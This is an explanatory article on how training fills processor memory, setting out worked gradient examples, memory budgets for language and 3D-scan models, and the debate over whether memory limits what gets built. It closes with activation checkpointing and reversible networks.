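# Training memory as a limit on large and high-resolution models, and whether memory-efficient training would widen what can be built

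## How training fills a processor's memory

Training memory is the memory a computer needs to train a neural network. It is usually several times, and sometimes hundreds of times, what the finished network needs to run. A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Training changes the weights over thousands or millions of small steps until the network's output is good enough to use. Most training runs on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips such as Google's TPUs. Each chip has a fixed amount of fast memory, and a training step that needs more than that fails.

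Two groups of builders run into the memory limit. Language models have billions of weights, and training must store several numbers for each. Networks for medical scans and video may be quite small, but a single input can hold millions of pixels, or voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. In *Low-Memory Neural Network Training*, Sohoni, Aberger and colleagues (2019) observed that people working with such data often had to use a smaller network or downsample the input, which loses information by reducing the number of pixels before the input enters the network. The other common fix is to train on a crop, a piece cut from the larger image. Whether memory therefore limits what people can build is in dispute, and much of the dispute depends on what takes up memory during training, and why.

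### One training step, worked by hand

*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) describes training as a repeated sequence of steps. The computer loads a batch, a small group of training examples, and moves it to the processor. In the forward pass, the model's layers process the batch from first to last to produce a prediction. A loss function compares the prediction with the right answer and returns one number, the loss, which is higher for worse predictions. The backward pass then works from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed. Finally, the optimizer uses the gradients to update the weights, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

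A network small enough for pencil and paper has three layers with one weight each (3, 0.5 and 4) and takes a single number as its input. Suppose the input is 2 and the right answer is 10. The forward pass goes:

- Layer 1: 3 × 2 = 6
- Layer 2: 0.5 × 6 = 3
- Layer 3: 4 × 3 = 12

The intermediate results, 6 and 3, are the activations. The prediction is 2 too high. If the loss is half the squared error, the backward pass starts with a signal equal to the error, 2. At each layer, the computer multiplies the signal by the number that entered the layer to get the gradient of that layer's weight, and multiplies the signal by the weight to get the signal for the layer before.

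- Layer 3: gradient 2 × 3 = 6, signal sent back 2 × 4 = 8
- Layer 2: gradient 8 × 6 = 48, signal sent back 8 × 0.5 = 4
- Layer 1: gradient 4 × 2 = 8

All three gradients are positive, so every weight should come down. If the optimizer subtracts a thousandth of each gradient, the weights become 2.992, 0.452 and 3.994, and the same input now gives about 10.8 instead of 12.

The second weight's gradient of 48 came from multiplying by 6, the output of the first layer, so the computer must either keep that 6 or compute it again. The forward pass produces the 6 near its start, and the backward pass needs it near its own end. Activations therefore accumulate throughout the forward pass, peak as it finishes, and are freed only as the backward pass uses them. In a network of a hundred layers, the first layer's output has to stay in memory while 99 layers run forward and 98 run backward.

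Real layers also include other operations, which differ in how much they need saved. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, part of the documentation for a widely used training library, gives the example of squaring, where the software saves x because the gradient of x² is 2x. Addition needs nothing saved. ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, needs one bit per number, as Sohoni and colleagues note.

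Running a finished network, called inference, uses only the forward pass. Once the 3 has been computed, the 6 is no longer needed, and the software can overwrite it. PyTorch's inference mode keeps no record for a backward pass. Peak memory is then roughly the weights plus the input and output of the largest layer, and adding layers of the same width barely changes the memory used by activations.

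### What sits in memory during training

The weights, their gradients, the optimizer's records and the activations take up nearly all the memory. The optimizer keeps records because the gradient from one small batch is noisy. Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared, and uses them to set the size of each change. The weights, gradients and running averages make up the training state, which grows with the number of weights. Activation memory grows with the number of examples in the batch, the size of each example, and the number and width of the layers.

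A fifth, usually smaller, item is the temporary workspace that single operations need. For example, training software often copies all the gradients into one continuous buffer before exchanging them between chips, and for a model with 1.5 billion weights that buffer alone can take 6 GB (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019, *ZeRO*).

The size of the training state depends on how many bytes each number takes up. Current practice is mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes use 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, which are quick to multiply, while the running averages stay in 32-bit (4-byte) numbers. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 bytes for each weight, 2 for its gradient and 8 for Adam's two averages, or 12 bytes per weight. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 840 GB of training state, of which the weights take up 140 GB.

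| What sits in memory | What it grows with | Size for 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Number of weights | 140 GB |
| Gradients | Number of weights | 140 GB |
| Optimizer state (Adam) | Number of weights | 560 GB |
| Activations | Batch size, input size, number and width of layers | Depends on the batch |
| Temporary workspace | Largest single operations | Varies |

Many estimates are higher than 12 bytes per weight. The change to a weight in one step is often so small that a 16-bit number rounds it away, so standard software also keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight. With that copy, Rajbhandari and colleagues get 16 bytes per weight. The 1.5 billion weights of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fill 3 GB, while its training state fills 24 GB. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also starts from 16 bytes, and reports that memory peaked at 175 GiB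 (188 GB) when an existing model of 8 billion weights was trained further on new data. Twelve bytes is therefore a minimum for ordinary uncompressed training with Adam, though FlashOptim's compressed formats use less.

Whether activations or training state takes up more memory depends on the job. Sohoni and colleagues profiled an image classifier and a translation model and found that activations took the most memory in both and weights the least. They attribute this partly to people tending to pick the largest batch that fits, to keep the GPU busy. *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026) reports that in language models, optimizer state is a substantial part of total memory at small batch sizes, while activations can account for nearly all of it at large ones.

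For transformers, the design behind today's language models, the balance has a formula. A transformer reads its input as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each as a list of h numbers; h is the model's width. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, went through one layer operation by operation, counted everything the backward pass needs, and arrived at

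activation memory per layer = s·b·h × (34 + 5·a·s/h) bytes,

where s is the number of tokens in each example, b the number of examples in the batch, and a the number of attention heads, the parallel units that compare every token with every other. Multiplied out, the second term contains s squared, because there is one score for every pair of tokens. Determined AI's *Activation Memory* notes that newer ways of computing attention avoid storing those scores, which leaves 34·s·b·h.

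A transformer layer has about 12h² weights, or 192h² bytes of training state at 16 bytes each. The ratio of activations to training state is therefore about 0.18 × s·b/h, which depends on the number of tokens in the batch relative to the width of the model. Determined AI puts activations for each example in the batch at about 0.2 times the training state for Llama 2 7B, which has 7 billion weights, and 0.02 times for a model with 530 billion weights. For a 7-billion-weight model trained on sequences a million tokens long, the ratio is about 50, so activations take up most of the memory, as they do in training on medical scans.

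### A small network with a large input

Networks for three-dimensional scans usually consist of convolutional layers, which slide a small filter over the volume. A layer with 32 channels produces 32 numbers, called activations, at every voxel. A scan of 512 × 512 × 512 voxels has about 134 million voxels, so the layer produces 4.3 billion activations, which take 8.6 GB at 2 bytes each. If the layer's filter spans 3 × 3 × 3 voxels and also reads 32 channels, it has under 28,000 weights. At 12 bytes per weight, their training state takes a third of a megabyte, about 1/26,000 of the memory the activations take.

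The same layer takes only 0.13 GB for a crop of 128 × 128 × 128 voxels, which is a quarter of the scan's length in each direction and so one sixty-fourth of its volume. Ten such layers at full resolution would take 86 GB for the whole scan and 1.3 GB for the crop. The weights are identical in both cases, so model size is almost no help in predicting whether a scan will fit in memory.

Researchers who train on real volumes run into the same limit. In *Fast and Accurate Monomodal 3D High Resolution Deep Registration* (2026), which aligns microscope images of fruit-fly larva brains, memory limited the resolution at which the team could train its network, even with only one image pair per step on an Nvidia H100 GPU. In *Coarse-to-Fine 3D MRI Reconstruction via Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), one training step on a magnetic resonance imaging volume of 512 × 512 × 320 exceeded the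 memory of an Nvidia GH200 for both of the networks tried. Inference needs much less memory because it skips the backward pass, and it did fit at that size for the network the paper proposes, but it still took 72.2 GiB.

Training on flat images also takes more memory as the images get larger. Training photographs are commonly 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels. A 4K video frame of 4096 × 2160 has 8.8 million, 176 times as many. Ojika, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing the Memory Bottleneck in AI Model Training*, use this comparison to explain why ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, can train without trouble on photographs but run out of memory on video frames. Its activation maps are in effect many copies of the input, so they grow with it.

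Vision transformers cut the picture into square patches and turn each into one token. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the photograph becomes 196 tokens and the frame 34,560. By the formula from Korthikanti and colleagues, one layer of a modest model with a width of 768 and 12 attention heads stores about 7 MB for the photograph and 73 GB for the frame. Attention scores take up nearly all of the frame's 73 GB. With attention code that does not store the scores, a layer needs 5 MB for the photograph and 0.9 GB for the frame, which is again 176 times as much.

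### When the memory runs out

A training run can finish on a slow processor, but it stops if the processor runs out of memory. *xMem* (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, 2025) describes how this happens in PyTorch. PyTorch takes large blocks of memory from the GPU, gives pieces of them to each operation, and keeps freed pieces for reuse. When no free piece is large enough for an operation, PyTorch requests another block. If the GPU has none left, PyTorch releases the memory it holds in reserve and tries again. If that also fails, the program stops with an out-of-memory error.

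A training run needs enough memory for the peak of each step, so a run that fits for only nine tenths of each step still crashes. Small details change that peak. Shi and colleagues show a case where freeing one piece of data earlier or later changed the requirement from 196 MB to 118 MB for the same data. Free memory can also be split into fragments too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw very large models run out of memory with over 30 percent still free.

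Shi and colleagues report that Microsoft and Meta each attributed 9 percent of the failed training jobs on their production clusters to running out of memory. Users can often fix such a crash in minutes by changing a setting. The figure counts crashes, so it is weak evidence either way about how many designs builders never tried because they knew the designs would not fit in memory.

Most people start by reducing the batch size, which cuts activation memory roughly in proportion. This need not hurt the result, because the software can process the original batch in small groups, add up the gradients, and update the weights only after the whole batch has gone through. Sohoni and colleagues explain that this is mathematically the same as processing the batch all at once, except in networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales numbers using averages over the examples processed together.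 Even with batch normalization, their image classifier lost no accuracy with groups as small as 10. *Scalable Unrolled Chains for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) uses groups of one image and updates the weights after every eight.

Reducing the batch size stops helping once the batch holds a single example, and one full scan at 8.6 GB per layer may already be too large. Smaller batches also do not shrink the training state, so they do not help a builder whose 840 GB of weights, gradients and averages do not fit. The remaining options are to shrink the input, shrink the network, spread the load over more memory, or find a way to store less during the step.

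### Capacity, bandwidth and computing speed

A modern training machine has several kinds of memory, and the faster kinds hold less. On-chip memory is part of the processor and is closest to the arithmetic units. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor, connected to it by a very wide link, and data normally has to be there for the processor to work on it at full speed. The host computer, which sends data to the processor, has a larger main memory. Disks are larger and slower still.

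The kinds of memory differ in size by factors of ten to a thousand. Google's TPU 8t, a chip for training large models, has 128 MB of on-chip memory and 216 GB of HBM that moves about 6.5 TB per second (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Nvidia lists its Rubin GPU with 288 GB of HBM at 19.2 TB per second. Two Rubin GPUs share one host processor with up to 1.5 TB of main memory, which runs at 1.2 TB per second according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. For on-chip speed and disks, the table uses Yuan and colleagues' figures for slightly older Nvidia machines. Its last column gives the time each kind of memory would need to move the 840 GB of training state once, ignoring whether the state would fit.

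| Memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to move 840 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip | 50 to 130 MB | about 80 TB/s | 0.01 seconds |
| HBM | 216 to 288 GB | 6.5 to 19.2 TB/s | 0.04 to 0.13 seconds |
| Host main memory | 1.5 TB | 1.2 TB/s | 0.7 seconds |
| Disk | 10 TB or more | 5 to 14 GB/s | 1 to 3 minutes |

The 840 GB would fill nearly three Rubin GPUs, without counting activations. It would fit easily in the host's main memory, but each pass over it there would take many times longer.

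A memory's capacity, the amount of data it can hold, determines whether a step can run at all. Bandwidth, the rate at which data moves in and out, affects only how long the step takes, as does the speed at which the processor does arithmetic. A Rubin GPU can do 4 million billion 16-bit operations per second, and its HBM can deliver 19.2 TB per second. That is about 200 operations for every byte delivered, or 400 for every 16-bit number. Multiplying large matrices reuses each number often enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. Many other operations do not, so the units wait for data.

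Bartoldson and colleagues rewrote the layers of ResNet-50 in a form that needs far fewer arithmetic operations, but the network ran slower because the new form moved more data. When they removed the normalization layers, which account for almost none of the arithmetic, it ran much faster. The run had enough memory capacity but was short of bandwidth, so a chip with twice as much HBM at the same bandwidth would not have helped. The phrase "memory wall" is used for both limits. Hardware engineers commonly use it for bandwidth, while *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* uses it for capacity, which limits how large a model and batch will fit.

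Adding memory capacity alone can leave training very slow. Ojika and colleagues, a team from Intel, Dell and the University of Florida with an obvious interest in large-memory servers, trained a segmentation network on whole brain scans, without cropping or downsampling, on a machine with 1.5 TB of main memory and no GPU. Training used close to 1 TB and took 30 seconds per scan. At that rate, 25 passes through the 484 training scans in their dataset would take about four days.

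## Three views of whether memory limits what gets built

The brain-scan run on a 1.5 TB server can support opposite conclusions. Whole scans fitted once the machine had enough memory, which suggests that memory had been the obstacle. But training was still slow, and fitting whole scans into memory does not show that training on them produces a better network than training on crops.

People who read such results differently usually disagree about which limit is binding, meaning which one would change what people build if it alone were relaxed. Doubling a chip's memory would help a builder whose design could finish training overnight but runs out of memory on the first step, but not one who has a month of GPU time and a design that needs a year.

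Some researchers think memory determines which networks and inputs people try. Others think builders can work around a memory shortage by spending more time or using more machines, so that computing time, data and money are the real limits. A third group doubts that the detail people discard to save memory was very useful.

### Memory limits which designs people try

Jain, Jain and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Checkmate* that the bottleneck for the best models was "now memory rather than data and compute availability", and they expected it to get worse. They start from the fact that training crashes when a network needs more memory than the chip has. They plotted the memory use of well-known networks beside the capacity of the GPU that each network's designers had used, and found that researchers quickly used up each increase in capacity. They also listed eight papers from 2012 to 2019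 whose authors named memory as a limit on their designs, including the papers that introduced the influential image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet.

*Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (Gal, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) describes how memory limits the training of language models. Stored activations grow in proportion to the number of layers, so builders with a fixed amount of memory have to limit either the model's depth or the batch size. With smaller batches, training on the same text takes more steps and more exchanges of data between chips, so a shortage of memory can look like a shortage of computing time.

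For medical scans, GPU memory often limits the input size. *Progressive Growing of Patch Size* (2025) deals with segmentation, the labelling of every voxel as, say, tumour or healthy tissue. It reports that standard practice is to use the largest crop that fits in GPU memory, usually with two crops per batch, so that the network sees as much surrounding anatomy as possible. Given more computing resources, the developers of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, increased the crop size before the batch size.

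In *Efficient High-Resolution Deep Learning*, Bakhtiarnia, Zhang and Iosifidis (2022) describe an effective maximum resolution, the largest image that a given network can handle on given hardware. For a leading crowd-counting network on a GPU with 11 GB of memory, it was about 1024 × 768 pixels, and that was for running the network, not training it. One team they quote could not train on its 6000 × 4000 photographs because the GPU ran out of memory. Larger images have to be shrunk or cut into pieces. Shrinking loses small objects, such as people in the distance. Cutting keeps them but loses anything that depends on the whole image, such as perspective, and can split an object between two pieces.

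Bakhtiarnia and colleagues also see problems with spreading the network over several GPUs and with waiting for GPUs with more memory. They say that using several GPUs gets very expensive at the highest resolutions, and that a car or drone can carry only so much hardware. In practice, they say, most people load the whole network onto each GPU and use any additional GPUs for larger batches or more experiments. As for waiting, cameras are improving too, and by one estimate the physical limit on image resolution is in the petapixels (a petapixel is a million billion pixels).

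The last step in the argument is that limited memory keeps some designs from being tried. Ojika and colleagues believe that most researchers choose a model that fits their hardware's memory instead of the best possible design, and that nobody would crop or shrink scans if they had enough memory. They give no count to support this, and one would be hard to make because untried designs don't get published.

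A recent industrial case comes closer to a test. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026) compare two GPUs that Meta uses to train recommendation models, which predict what a user will click on. AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200 have nearly the same arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth, but the MI350X holds 288 GB and the B200 holds 180 GB. With the extra memory, the team deepened a model that ranks posts in a feed from 8 attention layers to 16, which improved normalized entropy, a standard measure of prediction error, by 0.08 percent. Going to 20 layers brought the total improvement to 0.11 percent. The team says that even a 0.1 percent gain in a mature model typically takes months of work.

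In this case, more memory did change what people built, with little else different. The team comes from Meta and AMD, so it has some stake in the result. It also notes that the deeper model would have fitted on B200s if Meta had used more of them, so the extra memory only saved Meta the cost of more machines.

Some reported memory limits partly have other causes. *Fast and Accurate Monomodal 3D High Resolution Deep Registration*, the work on fruit-fly brains, reports that activation memory is its constraint. Measured memory use was about 0.8 GB per million voxels on a GPU with 93 GB, but training failed above roughly 45 million voxels, which would take only about 36 GB. The cause was how the GPU's code numbers voxels in very large volumes, so a GPU with twice the memory would have had the same limit.

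### Builders can buy memory with time and machines

Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Infinity*, point out that the largest language models grew more than a thousandfold in three years, from about 100 million weights to over 100 billion, while the memory of a single GPU grew only fivefold, from 16 GB to 80 GB. One chip's memory did not set the size of models because builders used sharding, which means splitting the training state or activations across many chips.

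*ZeRO-Infinity* adds offloading, which means keeping training state in the host computer's main memory or on disk and copying it to the GPU when a layer needs it. The Microsoft team behind it ran training steps for a model with 32 trillion weights on 512 GPUs. By their count of 20 bytes per weight, the training state took up 640 TB, about 40 times what those GPUs could hold. They concluded that "accelerator device memory is no longer a limitation on model scale or training efficiency", but added that training models of that size in a reasonable time "still requires massive leaps in compute". Their experiments measured how fast the steps ran and did not produce a finished model.

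Price is part of the case for buying memory. In *MegaTrain*, Yuan and colleagues put HBM at about $20 per GB, host memory at $5 to $12 and disk at about 10 cents. At those prices, the 840 GB of training state for a 70-billion-weight model would need about $16,800 of HBM, $4,200 to $10,100 of host memory, or $84 of disk. Host memory and disk are slower, so training with them takes longer. Builders can also save memory with a reversible network, which recalculates earlier activations from later ones instead of storing them. Gal and colleagues estimate that this typically takes 30 to 50 percent more computation.

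Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026), in *TRANSIT*, describe a system that moves data that doesn't fit in GPU memory to host memory. One training setup for Llama 4 Scout, a language model from Meta, needed about 4.3 TB of GPU memory and therefore 64 GPUs, regardless of how much computation it required. Across the models they tested, the system let them train on as few as half as many GPUs, with each remaining GPU keeping over 90 percent of its speed.

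A job run on half the GPUs, each at 90 percent speed, takes 2.2 times as long and uses 11 percent more GPU-hours. That is worthwhile for a lab that cannot get 64 GPUs. A lab that already has them gains much less, mainly shorter queues and less network traffic. Total GPU-hours fall only if each GPU runs faster, which happened in some setups with 17 to 33 percent fewer GPUs because the chips spent less time exchanging data.

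Some people who hold this view expect memory-efficient training to widen access. MegaTrain keeps the whole training state in host memory and passes one layer at a time through the GPU. It trained models of up to 120 billion weights on a single GPU with 1.5 TB of host memory. Yuan and colleagues think training at this scale is "less about GPU capacity and more about memory and compute organization". They have in mind people who adapt existing models to new tasks, which takes little computing but still requires memory for the full weights and optimizer records. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that adapting GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 128 GPUs just to fit the model, though 16 had enough computing power to finish in a reasonable time. Yuan and colleagues also cite a survey of 167 US universities, of which only two averaged more than one H100 GPU per student.

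The same facts support the less hopeful view that saving more memory changes little once a training step fits in memory. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated how long published models would take to train from scratch on the GPUs that university labs typically have. With default settings, 9 of 20 combinations of GPU type and size of Pythia model (a family of open language models) could not run, but with memory-saving methods all 20 could. The largest Pythia model they tested, with 6.9 billion weights, would still need an estimated 7,157 days, or almost 20 years, on two RTX 3090 consumer GPUs, compared with 77 days on eight A100 data-centre GPUs.

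MegaTrain is also limited by speed. On an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, it trained a 14-billion-weight model at 641 tokens per second. At that speed, a billion tokens take 18 days, which is bearable for adapting a model. A trillion tokens, a modest amount for training a large language model from scratch, would take 49 years. Rajbhandari and colleagues similarly hope chip designers will now concentrate on computing speed and on the bandwidth between chips.

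Most of the evidence for this case comes from language models, which leaves a serious gap. In those models, the training state is large and each part of it is needed only a few times per step. In a network for medical scans, activations take up nearly all the memory, so offloading the state saves almost no memory. MegaTrain can also recompute activations, but the GPU still has to hold those of the layer it is working on. For one very large scan, the activations of a single layer may not fit unless the software also splits them into pieces.

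### Most of the discarded detail does not matter

Neighbouring pixels usually look alike, and so do neighbouring video frames. People who hold this view argue that a full-size input therefore uses most of its memory on repetition, and that a network does better with a small copy of the whole input and a sharp copy of the few parts that matter.

In *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for giving models that answer questions about long videos many small frames and a few sharp ones. These models can read a limited number of tokens, and one full-resolution frame uses as many as 16 frames shrunk to a quarter of the width and height, so using only sharp frames leaves out most of the video. They found that many small frames generally worked better than a few sharp ones, and that adding a handful of sharp frames recovered much of what shrinking had lost. The software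 can choose the sharp frames by using markers already in the video file, which often fall at scene changes, or by looking for frames that match the question. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that reading text and recognising fine attributes still need high resolution. Their experiments also used finished models, and training may need detail that a finished model can do without.

Ji (2026), in *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?*, compared the gradients from full-size and shrunken pictures in diffusion models, which learn to generate pictures by removing random noise from them. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so a smaller copy of a very noisy picture should teach the network nearly the same thing. When the pictures went from 1024 to 768 pixels a side, which removes 44 percent of the pixels, the gradients stayed close for noise levels between 0.65 and 0.95, where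 0 is a clean picture and 1 is pure noise.

Using smaller images only in noise ranges that had passed this kind of check cut training time by 14.6 percent. Some difference in gradients remained at every noise level, because a smaller image has fewer tokens and the network processes it somewhat differently. Ji also trained only small add-ons to an existing image generator. Training steps outside those noise ranges still ran at full size, so the method reduces training time but not peak memory.

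*Coarse-to-Fine 3D MRI Reconstruction via Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators* describes a method that lowers peak training memory. Training on the full volume did not fit in memory, so the team trained the network at a quarter or half of full resolution, then ran it at full resolution without further training. This works because each of the network's filters covers a fixed physical distance, however many voxels that distance contains, so the same filter can be used on a finer grid.

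Even Bakhtiarnia and colleagues, who worry about lost resolution, accept that gigapixel photographs of animals would probably not help a network classify the animals. They add that this depends on the task, since shrinking a gigapixel photograph of a crowd to ordinary high definition can reduce several people to a single pixel.

Software that uses a low-resolution copy of an image to choose where to look can only choose what is still visible in that copy. In fruit-fly brains, much of the anatomical signal is in structures only a few voxels across, and some of these may disappear in the copy. The approach is safest when something else, such as a user's question or a doctor's mark on the scan, shows where to look.

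### Where the three views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once the job is specified. Rajbhandari and colleagues say that training a model with hundreds of billions of weights from scratch can take millions of GPU-hours, while adapting it takes far fewer. Memory may therefore be the binding limit for a company adapting the model, while computing time is the binding limit for the company that trained it. A network that identifies animals may lose no accuracy when photographs are shrunk, while one that counts people in a crowd loses a lot.

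The MRI team's work fits all three views. Their chip had too little memory to train at full resolution. They acknowledge that they could have done so with more chips or with recomputation, but they chose to train on less detail.

Some researchers hold parts of more than one view. *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026), which describes a system closely related to MegaTrain, begins by saying that memory capacity, more than computation, increasingly limits model size. The system avoids the GPU's memory limit by using host memory, which then becomes the limit. At 12 bytes per weight, 300 billion weights need 3.6 TB of host memory.

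Jain and colleagues call memory the bottleneck, but they also calculated that recomputing some activations would let a segmentation network train on 61 images at a time, instead of the usual maximum of 16, while adding at most one forward pass. Khandelwal and colleagues found that in some settings memory-saving methods cut training time by up to 71 percent, because the freed memory allowed larger batches. In those settings, a shortage of memory had been slowing training, as Gal and colleagues argue.

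### The questions that divide them

The remaining disagreement comes down to five questions that experiments, prices and the published record can answer.

| Question | Finding that would point to memory as the binding limit | Finding that would point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| What does it cost to save memory? | Training becomes several times slower or less accurate | Results stay the same for a modest amount of extra computing |
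| Will new chips have enough memory? | HBM stays scarce, and models and scans outgrow it | Capacity grows faster than builders' needs |
| How much accuracy do crops and shrunken inputs lose? | Accuracy keeps rising up to full size | Accuracy levels off well below full size |
| What do builders do with freed memory? | They build larger or sharper models that work better | They train the same models with larger batches |
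| How long does training take once it fits? | It finishes within the builder's budget | It would take years |

People who think memory limits design should change their minds if builders who get more memory mostly keep their old designs. Ojika and colleagues' whole-scan network is slight evidence against their view. It scored 0.82 on the Dice coefficient, close to the best results of the time but not better. The coefficient measures how well the predicted tumour overlaps the real one, with 1 as a perfect match. The test was weak, since they trained for only 25 passes and used one of the four types of scan available.

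The hardest test of the view that builders can overcome memory limits by spending more is a training job in which activations take up most of the memory. If a well-funded team with plenty of time still cannot train on full scans or long videos, or can do so only at an absurd price, then the success of offloading for language models does not carry over to such jobs.

People who think the discarded detail is redundant should change their minds if accuracy keeps improving as inputs get larger, but only if the networks being compared get the same amount of computing. Larger inputs take more computing time, so a network that does better on full scans may have benefited from the extra arithmetic rather than the extra detail. One that does worse may have needed longer training than it got.

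## Saving memory while keeping the exact gradient

Four methods reduce the memory a training step needs and still compute the exact gradient, apart from rounding. Any of them would still give the second weight in the three-layer example a gradient of 48. Activation checkpointing and reversible networks keep fewer activations in memory. Sharding and offloading move the training state off a GPU that cannot hold it. A method that helps someone train a language model may therefore be useless to someone training on scans.

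### Recomputing activations

In the three-layer example, the computer could have thrown away the 6 from the first layer and multiplied 2 by 3 again when the backward pass needed it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, took this idea from older work on computing derivatives automatically and turned it into a general recipe for neural networks. For a chain of n layers, it goes:

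1. Divide the layers into k segments of equal length.
2. Run the forward pass, keeping only the activations that enter each segment. These are the checkpoints.
3. Go to the last segment, run it forward again from its checkpoint, and this time keep all its activations.
4. Run the backward pass through that segment, free its activations, and repeat with the segment before it.

Suppose a network of n layers is split into k equal segments, with one checkpoint stored for each. Training then needs to hold at most the k checkpoints and the n/k activations of one segment. If all layers are the same size, the total is k + n/k layers' worth of activations. Using more segments makes each one shorter but adds checkpoints. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to k, 1 − n/k², is zero, which gives k = √n and a total of 2√n.

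Splitting 100 layers into ten segments of ten requires memory for 20 layers' activations instead of 100. The exact number of segments matters little, since five segments of 20 layers and 20 segments of five both require memory for 25.

Checkpointing runs every layer forward twice. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so the second forward pass makes a training step about a third longer. *Know What You Need* (Ahmed and Oyallon, 2026) likewise puts the extra computation at up to 33 percent.

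Chen and colleagues reduced the memory for a 1,000-layer image classifier from 48 GB to 7 GB. This is about a sevenfold reduction, less than the nearly 16-fold reduction predicted by the square-root rule. Real layers differ in size, so equal segments are rarely the best choice, and their software searches for good places to divide the network.

Builders who need to save more memory can apply the same recipe within each segment. If the computer keeps only the activations at the middle of the chain, then at the middle of each half, and so on, it stores only about log₂ n layers' activations at a time, or 7 for a chain of 100. But it runs each layer forward just over four times on average, so the training step takes about twice as long. Chen and colleagues doubted that many people would use this version.

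It is more common to recompute less. Chen and colleagues suggested keeping the results of convolutions, which take a lot of arithmetic, and recomputing the normalization and ReLU operations that follow them, which take very little. In transformers, recomputing attention scores saves even more memory for the computation it adds. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation of attention, recomputes the scores in the GPU's on-chip memory during the backward pass, and Ahmed and Oyallon call the extra computation negligible. Multiplying by a layer's large weight matrices takes much more computation, so software that recomputes selectively usually keeps the outputs of those multiplications.

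The square-root rule helps deep networks much more than shallow ones. For the ten convolutional layers whose activations take 86 GB on a full scan, three segments would need about seven layers' worth of memory, or 60 GB, a saving of only 30 percent. Repeated halving would reduce memory to about 34 GB and make each training step roughly one and a half times as long.

To backpropagate through one of these layers, the GPU has to hold at least two 8.6 GB arrays at once, such as the gradient arriving at the layer and the gradient leaving it. Checkpointing therefore cannot get this scan under 17 GB unless the software also cuts the layer into tiles, as some systems do with pathology slides. For video, checkpointing can be applied across frames as well as layers.

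### Networks that can run in reverse

Checkpointing still has to store checkpoints. A reversible network needs none, because the computer can work out each layer's input from later activations.

Most modern networks are close to having this property. A typical layer adds a correction to its input, so that p(l+1) = p(l) + f(p(l)), where p(l) is the list of activations entering layer l and f is everything the layer computes. But finding p(l) from p(l+1) means subtracting f(p(l)), which requires knowing p(l) already. The midpoint network described by Gal and colleagues gets around this by adding the correction to the activations from one layer earlier:

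p(l+1) = p(l−1) + 2h·f(p(l))

Here h is a fixed number that sets the size of each correction. Rearranging gives

p(l−1) = p(l+1) − 2h·f(p(l))

and everything on the right is known to a computer that holds the last two sets of activations.

Suppose each layer holds a single number, f squares its input, and 2h is 0.5. If the first two activations are 1 and 2, the forward pass gives:

- p(2) = 1 + 0.5 × 2² = 3
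- p(3) = 2 + 0.5 × 3² = 6.5

The computer can now forget everything except 3 and 6.5. In the backward pass it recovers the others:

- p(1) = 6.5 − 0.5 × 3² = 2
- p(0) = 3 − 0.5 × 2² = 1

The computer only runs f forwards, even when it reverses the update, so f does not have to be reversible. It can be squaring, which gives 4 for both 2 and −2, or an entire transformer layer.

As the backward pass reaches each layer, the computer runs f again to recover the earlier activations, computes the gradients, and frees the memory. Activation memory therefore does not grow with the number of layers. Gal and colleagues could raise the largest batch from 6 examples to 58 on GPUs with 24 GB, and from 26 to 257 on an H100 with 80 GB. The ordinary network they compared against stored every activation, so the gain over a checkpointed network would be smaller.

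#### Stability and rounding

Computers round numbers, and a small error in the last two activations can grow as the computer works back through the layers. The usual way to study this is to let f multiply its input by a number, λ. Activations that change by a constant factor r at each layer then satisfy

r² − 2hλ·r − 1 = 0, so r = hλ ± √(1 + h²λ²)

The two possible factors multiply to −1. If one has size greater than 1, it makes activations grow in the forward pass. The other then has size less than 1, and an error that follows it grows when the computer runs the layers in reverse. Training is stable in both directions only if both factors have size 1, which happens when λ is imaginary and hλ has size at most 1. Such a layer rotates its input without stretching it.

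Even a mild violation, such as hλ = 0.1, gives factors of about 1.105 and −0.905, so an error could grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 layers. The 16-bit numbers used in training are accurate to one part in 2,000 at best, so the amplified error would swamp the recovered activations.

A real layer behaves as if it had many values of λ at once, unlike a single multiplication. Gal and colleagues accept that a useful network may need some signals to grow and others to shrink, which breaks the strict condition. They also tested a "leapfrog" network, which is stable for real negative values of λ instead of imaginary ones. In their main experiments, they used a variant of the midpoint update that behaves, on average, like an ordinary network.

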